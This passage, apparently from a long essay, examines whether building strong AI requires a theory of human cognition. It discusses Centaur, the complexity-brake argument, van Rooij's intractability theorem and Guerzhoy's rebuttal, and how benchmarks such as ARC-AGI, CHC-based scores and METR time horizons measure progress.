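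Several replies disputed the standard. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, argued that many early researchers never intended to create one coherent field. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, described the field as thriving. Bender (2019), in *The value of diversity in cognitive science*, pointed out that two of the indicators relied on only one of the Cognitive Science Society's two journals.

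Bender's objection weakens the finding about psychology's dominance, but does not affect the differences between university courses. Cooper may well be right about the founders, and a field can be productive without being unified. Even so, cognitive science has many theories of particular abilities and no agreed account of how they fit together, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build strong AI from a theory of the mind.

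### Language models as models of people

Some researchers now hope that AI can help supply the missing unified theory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and trained the model to predict only the choices. They added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's, and training took about five days on one chip.

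Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants it had not seen. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama. These percentages were converted from the logarithmic scores in the paper. Centaur also did better when they changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a two-option game.

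Predicting someone's next choice from all their previous ones is easier than behaving like a person from scratch. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds switch halfway through. A model that repeats the player's last choice will predict most choices correctly, because players seldom switch, but it may never switch when it plays by itself. When the researchers let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly after the odds changed, and in some runs not at all. Their comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model rather than from people. But they found a similar problem with human data in another game, where people explore more when they have more turns left and Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration in that game using different measures, so the result seems to depend on the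 measure.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks after either deleting the instructions or replacing them with an order always to press J. Centaur did worse than with the proper instructions, but it still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices instead of understanding the task. This is persuasive evidence of how Centaur gets some of its accuracy. The order to press J is a less fair test, because Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict what people did, and those people had never been told to press J.

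Science (2025) reported that other critics complained Centaur could recall far more digits than any human and respond faster than any human could. A model of human memory without the limit Miller described in 1956 does not reproduce one of the field's best-known findings.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that even if Centaur's predictions were perfect, it would be a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. Cognitive science itself began by rejecting theories that dealt only with behaviour. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in Marr's terms that a model may match people at the computational level by solving the same task, yet differ at the algorithmic level, in how it solves it. They recommend comparing several models that differ in known ways to find out which features a model needs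 to reproduce a human pattern, whereas a single model that fits shows at most that such a model is possible.

Centaur may be more useful as a tool for finding theories than as a theory. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and an existing model did not, and used them to improve that model. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the improved model was "as predictive as Centaur yet still interpretable".

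A team that included some of Centaur's makers has automated this kind of search. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose rival theories as short programs, design experiments for which the theories predict different results, run them on people recruited online, and rewrite whichever theory does worse. Participants chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. One theory the system found was that each extra point in a rating counts for less than the one before. The researchers confirmed this theory's distinctive predictions in a new, preregistered study.

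Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, then ran the same system with Centaur in place of the people and tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real participants. The better theory's predictions of how many people would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points. The two rules the search had started from did worse. Following the most reliable expert who has a preference was off by about 33 points, and counting the experts on each side was off by about 40. Beating such crude rules is not much of an achievement. It is more impressive that the theory did almost as well as those the system had developed from these same ten experiments, which were off by about 13 points.

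Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator with many faults can still be useful for comparing theories, because it only has to be right about the differences between them. They expect the simulator to fail when the theories make nearly the same predictions, or when an experiment is too unlike those Centaur was trained on. In both cases, they recommend going back to human participants.

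## Must strong AI wait until the human mind is understood?

A rule for how people choose between two products is a very small piece of a theory of the mind. Because such theories have progressed slowly, many people have concluded that strong AI is far off. They reason that nobody can build a mind without understanding how minds work, and that nobody will understand this for a long time. Some optimists also link strong AI to brain science, but they think brain science is advancing fast and conclude that strong AI is near.

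### The complexity brake

The best-known statement of the pessimistic argument is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" by 2045, when machines would have surpassed human intelligence. Allen and Greaves thought his schedule would require "a massive acceleration" of research on the brain, but they expected a slowdown, which they called the complexity brake. They argued that understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more", because scientists find more variation the more closely they look (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

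According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves recognised three ways to get the software for strong AI: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They did not simply assume that strong AI requires a theory of the brain, so they had to argue that all three would take a long time. They dismissed the third partly because the AI programs of the day were brittle and could not generalise. A year later, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and creating something from scratch began to look more promising.

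The difficulty of understanding the human mind may be real. Ozkirli (2025) argues in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* that we should expect the lack of robust links between brain measurements and behaviour, and that complexity may make it impossible to reduce behaviour to brain activity.

Kurzweil believed that technological progress speeds itself up, so that the 21st century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He thought brain scanning would follow the same pattern and expected researchers to have working models of every brain region by the late 2020s. *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), his answer to Allen, also estimates how much information the brain's design contains. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million because so much of it is repetitive, and roughly half of that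 concerns the brain. A description that short must specify a limited number of patterns that the growing brain repeats, rather than trillions of separately designed circuits, and experience supplies much of the remaining variation.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks every circuit has its own design. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes come to 200 million bits, a fifth of what Turing allowed for a machine that could play the imitation game. But a short recipe can still be hard to find. Someone trying a billion passwords a second might need 3,000 years to find a 20-digit password. The genome is also not the whole recipe, because it works only inside a living cell that can already read it.

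Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, favoured duplication, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. But anyone who copies a brain still has to know which details to copy. In 1986 biologists published a wiring map of the 302 nerve cells of a small worm, *C. elegans*. For decades nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from the map alone, partly because it does not show how strong the connections are. This is also a problem for Kurzweil, because understanding of the brain may not improve as fast as brain imaging.

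### Creativity and relevance

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch thought that the missing theory was philosophical rather than biological. In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch (2012) argued that AGI must be possible, because a universal computer can imitate any physical system, including a brain. Yet he thought the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, because nobody could yet specify how people create new explanations, and so nobody could write a program to do it. He denied that people create them by extrapolating from experience. He had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with "19", but he was not surprised when it began with "20", because he knew how calendars work.

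Deutsch allowed that a single, exceptionally good idea might be all that was missing. That is no particular reason to expect a long delay, because someone might have the idea next year or in a century. His pessimism depends more on a point from one of his talks, which Siskin lists in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*: "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." This would be true if general intelligence depended on one ability that ordinary AI lacked completely. But the claim is hard to test, because anyone who believes it can dismiss each new achievement as mere AI. To make it testable, Deutsch would need to say in advance what a machine without creativity could never do.

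The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had criticised connectionism in 1988, argued in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that the symbolic approach was limited too. He thought symbol processing could explain only fairly self-contained abilities, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. Ordinary reasoning may draw on anything a person knows. The news that there will be no wind tomorrow upsets your plans if you mean to sail to Chicago, but not if you mean to drive. Whether the news matters depends on everything else you believe and intend, not on the words "no wind" themselves. Checking every belief would take too long, especially as some facts matter only in combination. A person with just 1,000 beliefs would have about 10³⁰¹ combinations to consider. Fodor concluded that cognitive scientists did not know how people work out what is relevant.

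In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) interprets Fodor as suggesting that human-level thinking may take an impossible amount of computing. He notes that Fodor does not claim people always solve the problem of deciding what is relevant exactly. People often overlook relevant facts, so a machine needs only a good shortcut. Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that a mention of the wind affects what it writes about sailing more than what it writes about driving, and the model does not search through a list of beliefs. Engineers got this far without the theory Fodor thought was missing, though he might not have accepted this as a solution.

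Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They add that people live in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, which roughly means that even a long record of the past may be a poor guide to the future. They may be right that nobody can model a person exactly, but strong AI does not have to be a model of a person. People also have only the past to learn from, so a machine would match them by coping with surprises about as well as they do.

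### Building without a theory

Natural selection involves no understanding, yet it produced human minds, so a theory of the mind is not strictly necessary for building one. Working without a theory might take very long, however. Evolution took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to ours. Turing hoped that people improving a child machine would be faster.

Engineers often compare strong AI to flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a theory of birds, and their aeroplane did not flap its wings. But in 1901 they had built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of about 200 small model wings, because the published figures had proved unreliable. Inventors may need to know a good deal about a task even if they can do without a theory of how nature performs it. Flight is also much easier to recognise than general intelligence, so the makers of a flying machine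 can see at once whether a change has helped.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), who had helped develop reward-prediction learning, concluded from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation" had beaten methods based on human knowledge "by a large margin". Building in human knowledge usually helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a general method with far more computing power overtakes the specialised one. For example, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

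Sutton agreed with Allen and Greaves that minds are enormously complex, but he concluded that if a mind's contents are too complex for people to write down, researchers should build methods that can discover them. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* gives a related reason to distrust theories from the laboratory. The best solution to a toy problem may not be the best at full scale, especially if a theorist designed the problem to show off a theory.

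The history is less one-sided than Sutton suggests. Grandmasters helped tune the rules by which the 1997 chess computer judged positions, and people designed the convolutional networks that succeeded at image recognition. His examples also come from tasks where success is easy to score. General methods may do less well on tasks where nobody can tell the program whether it has succeeded.

Language models are now the best evidence that people can build capable systems before they can explain them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which publishes the company's research on the inner workings of these models, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from several laboratories and universities, describes what remained to be solved.

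Engineers also built working AI without first explaining how people learn. *The New Associationism* (2026) opens with the words "AI works", yet notes that there is still no well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning. Developers do have good practical knowledge of training, including which designs learn well and roughly how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. They can use this knowledge to produce a system, but it does not explain how the finished system thinks.

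A pessimist can still reply that language models are not strong AI, and that supplying whatever they lack will require a theory of the human mind. The pessimist may be right, but needs some reason to think that the missing abilities, unlike those the models already have, cannot come from more learning.

### The Ingenia Theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument that learning cannot be enough. It offers a mathematical proof that nobody can create human-like intelligence from data in any realistic amount of time.

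They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. A situation is a string of up to *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complex situations can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit *K*, for which

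Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The last term, ε(*n*), is a small margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². Suppose people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things in every situation. Picking at random then succeeds 1% of the time, and if *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², the program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time.

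The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no errors, distortions or irrelevant material. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and needs only a small chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program is certain to exist. They simplify the task so that they can conclude that the real one is at least as hard.

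The theorem states that the task is intractable, meaning that no efficient method can solve it. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. At size 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second 40 trillion years. The proof shows that no efficient method exists for Ingenia's problem if certain other problems are as hard as nearly all computer scientists believe, but it does not show that the problem takes exactly 2ⁿ steps.

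To prove this, van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given strings of digits, each string labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

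Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh strings. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, because the promise leaves no other possibility. If repeated attempts all failed to beat chance, there would almost certainly be no perfect predictor. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara's result rules out.

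Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that strong AI is possible in principle but not in practice, at least by this route. They call any system that engineers build in the near future a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They draw the same conclusion about broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building these abilities separately would not help, because an efficient way to build and combine the parts would be an efficient way to build the whole.

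### The gap in the proof

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a flaw in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every such source, but it does not rule out an efficient method for learning from human behaviour.

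Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that computers have already learned. The proof contains no mathematical description of human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" without changing any of the steps. Learning to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, would then be intractable, yet a convolutional network learned to do it in 2012. Learning to tell bright images from dark ones would be intractable too.

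Some sources of data are impossible to learn from efficiently, as far as anyone knows. Cryptographers design certain functions so that nobody can work backwards from their outputs. Human behaviour has much more structure. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and speakers mostly obey the grammar of their language. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe this structure mathematically and show that it is still too hard to learn.

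One possible repair relies on people's ability to follow an algorithm with pen and paper. If they can follow any algorithm, their behaviour might include data as hard to learn from as cryptographic data. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the steps people write down, learning may become easier. If the data leave out those steps, that omission may be the only reason the problem is hard. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but this shows nothing interesting about human intelligence. People may also use only algorithms similar to known ones, whose code could be in the training data.

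Another obstacle is that every learning method has built-in tendencies that suit some problems better than others. Convolutional networks suit photographs because they look for the same patterns everywhere in an image. An unknown method might suit human behaviour equally well, and van Rooij and colleagues have not ruled this out. Guerzhoy does not claim that such a method exists, and he points out that nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either.

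His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The appendix to the original paper requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution" of the data, which is far more than anyone building strong AI needs. Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. The same year, van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without addressing the objection. They wrote that the sun would die out before anyone created AGI by machine learning.

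Even a repaired theorem might not rule out strong AI. It concerns how fast the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Human beings handle situations of limited complexity, and nobody knows how hard the problem is at that level. The theorem also concerns matching human behavior, whereas strong AI needs human-level ability and does not have to reproduce people's characteristic mistakes. For example, a machine that always found a better chess move than a person would fail to match human behavior without being any worse at chess.

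Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can efficiently produce creatures with human-level language, then either our existence was an exponentially unlikely event, or the standard belief that certain problems are intractable is false. He prefers to doubt the standard belief. But his earlier objection suggests a simpler explanation, that the problem is intractable in general but evolution only had to solve an easier case.

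### What a theory could still provide

A theory of the mind might still help machines learn from less experience. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained the larger Llama 3.1 model on more than 100,000 times as many. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) accepts that building AI without drawing on human thought is "perfectly reasonable", but expects that studying how people learn will help with tasks they do well. It gives the example of the video game Frostbite, where a network with 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as a professional with two hours of practice.

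Engineers have since narrowed such gaps. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched or beat the human benchmark on about half of 26 Atari games after two hours' play of each. It learned how each game worked and used this to plan ahead, which the 2016 paper had described as a strength of human learners. Researchers can reach the same idea from psychology or from engineering. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) still draws lessons from cognitive science for machines that learn on their own. Efficient learning matters most where examples are scarce, as they are for a new employee learning the habits of a particular office. A machine that cannot learn from so few examples falls short of strong AI, even if it was trained on a vast amount of text.

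Reliability is another reason to want a theory. Van Rooij and Guest point out that people could predict the tides from tables long before they could explain them. But a table is little help at a harbour where nobody has recorded the tides. Developers who know their models mainly from tests are in a similar position when users do something new.

Finally, people might build strong AI but be unable to agree that they had. Nobody can test a machine on everything a person can do, so testers must choose a sample of tasks and infer the rest. This works fairly well with people, because someone who can do one thing can usually do certain others. It may fail for a machine that learned differently. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* recommends the methods psychologists use for such problems, including careful experiments and a search for other explanations of a good score. Those methods can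 show that a machine passed a test by a shortcut, but deciding which abilities to test requires some theory of what general intelligence consists of.

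## Can tests and theories of cognition measure the distance left?

A test can show how far off strong AI is only if machines score higher as they get closer to it. A pass-or-fail test can give the same result to machines of very different ability. ELIZA, a 1960s keyword program, and GPT-4o, which can write working software, both failed to convince most interrogators that they were human. The test also can't distinguish a machine that passes from a better one that passes too.

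Using the win rate instead of a verdict doesn't solve the problem. In Jones and Bergen's main experiment, ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, which would put ELIZA slightly closer to human intelligence. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, tried another kind of grading, in which language models play all the parts. One model questions a partner and has to decide whether it is a second copy of itself or a rival pretending to be it. Rivals that are harder to catch score higher. The resulting ranking of nine models was much like the one from standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are, and because no human took part, this one can't show how far the best model is from a person either.

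### Chess, pronouns and coloured grids

Researchers have repeatedly thought that a single task, such as chess, would require general intelligence. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not hold a conversation.

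In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with Winograd schemas. In one example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so a machine seemed to need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019 language models were getting about 90%.

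Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on words that tend to occur together. They collected about 44,000 new problems and removed those that a program could solve from such associations. The best model then scored 79%, while people scored 94%. Four years later GPT-4 reached 87.5% on the harder set.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a set of visual puzzles in 2019 that is now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly on these puzzles for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5% on it,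 according to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026), which takes its figures from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. The third version consists of small games without instructions. The best score on it was about 30% that August, and GPT-6 Astra doubled this in September.

When optimists complain that sceptics keep moving the goalposts, sceptics answer that machines passed each test by using a shortcut. The sceptics are clearly right about chess. They also had a good case about the Winograd schemas in 2019, because Sakaguchi and colleagues had removed the suspected shortcut and measured how far scores fell. Without such an experiment, the claim that a machine relied on a shortcut is a guess, and GPT-4's result shows that even a well-supported claim can stop being true within a few years.

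The optimists' complaint is stronger now than in 1997, because a single system passes many different tests. Since nobody built the system specifically for pronouns, grids or games, it is less likely to be using a separate trick for each. But it could still be passing them all through something short of general ability, such as training on large amounts of material resembling the tests.

Makers of new tests often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, as Phan and colleagues did for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Scores on such a test start low however capable the models are, so a low first score isn't evidence that strong AI is far away.

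Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. This rule seems fair to both sides of the debate, because sceptics can keep proposing new tests, but only ones that most people would pass. However, it doesn't measure how many such tasks remain.

### The ingredients missing in 2017

Cognitive scientists can offer a list of abilities instead of a single task. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which Brenden Lake and colleagues published in its final form in 2017, named several that people have and the neural networks of the day mostly lacked. These included a child's sense of how objects move and how other people think, the ability to build new ideas out of old ones, an understanding of causes, and "learning to learn", which means using past learning to pick up new tasks quickly.

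Most of these have since appeared, at least in part:

- **Learning to learn.** In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Its parameters did not change, however, so it kept nothing once the conversation ended.
- **Combining ideas.** In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary network on many small invented languages. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did.
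- **Other minds.** In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs and hints, but did worse at spotting when someone had made a social blunder.
- **Causes.** In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could usually say which of two quantities causes the other, such as altitude and temperature. It had probably read about many of the pairs.
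- **Everyday physics.** In 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues showed models videos of possible and impossible events. Most did about as well as guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

Lake and colleagues were right that these things were missing. But their list couldn't be used to estimate a date, since some items arrived within three years and one was still largely absent after eight. Engineers got most of the items by training larger models on more data, without building in the mechanisms psychologists had described. The list also left out the ability to store new memories long-term, on which GPT-5 later scored zero.

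### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

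"Difficulty" here means how much the task differs from what the learner has already met. Prior knowledge and experience are measured in bits of information. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same task, and each starts with 1,000 bits of relevant knowledge. If one needs 1,000 bits of experience and the other needs 9,000, the divisors add up to 2,000 and 10,000, so the first learner is five times as intelligent at that task by this measure.

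Nobody can calculate the full formula, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves each task, and no general method can find that length. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute. They require only knowledge that young children have, such as counting and recognising objects, and they give the solver only a few examples. However, the test can't prevent a developer from training a model on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand.

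The games in ARC-AGI-3 come closer to Chollet's idea, because testers count how many actions a player needs. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, so it learned these games at least as fast as people do. Whether it learned as efficiently depends on whether one also counts its training, which would make its efficiency much lower. One could answer that people start with the results of half a billion years of evolution, which are just as hard to count.

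Astra's score also depended on the software around it. It got 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% on the same games with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same, so 37 points of apparent distance came from the software. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, since that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then seems more intelligent in better software, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent.

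### Ten scores and their average

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying how people's scores on many mental tests correlate. The two models scored as follows, with each component worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
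| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models.

Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in taking the list from an existing theory, because a developer can't drop an ability after seeing that its system lacks it. But psychologists found the ten abilities by looking at how people differ, so the theory would leave out any ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, and a machine might lack such an ability.

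The total can also hide a disabling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a machine with full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing memories, which would score 90 yet forget each day's work by the next morning. They recommend reporting all ten scores. They add that developers often use one strength to cover for a weakness, for instance by giving a model a very long text to read each time because it can't remember what it read before. They think this fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

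*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposed penalising uneven scores. One way is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The machine with nine perfect scores and a zero has an ordinary average of 90 but a geometric mean of 0. Fourati's measure averages the results of a range of such formulas, from lenient to very strict. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24, compared with the ordinary average of 58 that he uses for GPT-5.

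Penalties of this kind can also exaggerate a weakness. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on storing memories instead of zero, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to about 39, though the machine would hardly have been more useful. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and his results depend partly on which number he chose. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. A match at one date is weak support, especially since another model scored 92.5% on that test less than a year later. How much a weakness matters also depends on the job, since a machine without lasting memory may translate very well but be a very poor personal assistant.

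It is also unclear what a person would score on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 stands for someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree guarantees. If a typical educated adult would score 85, GPT-5 was 28 points below that adult, although it was 43 points below 100.

In a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues propose answering this by testing people as well as machines. The framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Testers would give machines and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then report what percentage of the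 people each machine outperformed on each faculty.

Beating the median person on all ten faculties is a higher standard than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it, since (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it must be well below half. A machine could therefore match a great many people without meeting this standard.

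The framework has not yet produced any measurements. The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026 they announced a public contest to create the missing tests. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they leave speed off their list and measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware. Speed accounts for 7 of GPT-5's 43 missing points, so about a sixth of the measured gap depends on which list is used.

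### Scores in late 2026

In early 2025, the best model answered 8% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% using tools. Hardly anyone could answer these questions outside their own field, so the model is far ahead of a typical adult on this test.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's announcement reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Judging Astra by mathematics alone would greatly overestimate its ability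 to do freelance work.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) roughly applies Chollet's stopping rule. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were developed from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question, their average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

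Most benchmarks report something like the first of these figures, but long jobs depend more on the second. Suppose a machine gets each step of a job right 97% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never notices them. It will complete five steps without error 86% of the time, but 100 steps only 5% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they catch many of them. A machine that checked its own work could also do far better than 5%.

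None of these percentages measures the distance left to strong AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. A rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark might reflect a great advance or a trivial one. Combining benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many of them into one index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. The index shows which model is stronger, but no point on it marks human ability.

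### From 27 hours to a working month

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. Agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model's predicted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for an 80% success rate, which are shorter. A model with a 27-hour horizon may take much less than 27 hours to finish a task that takes people that long.

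The best time horizon, meaning the length of software task an AI agent completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12), or 6.2 times as long. Reaching it would take about 2.6 more doublings, or 9.5 months. On this trend, AI agents would complete month-long software tasks half the time by about September 2027.

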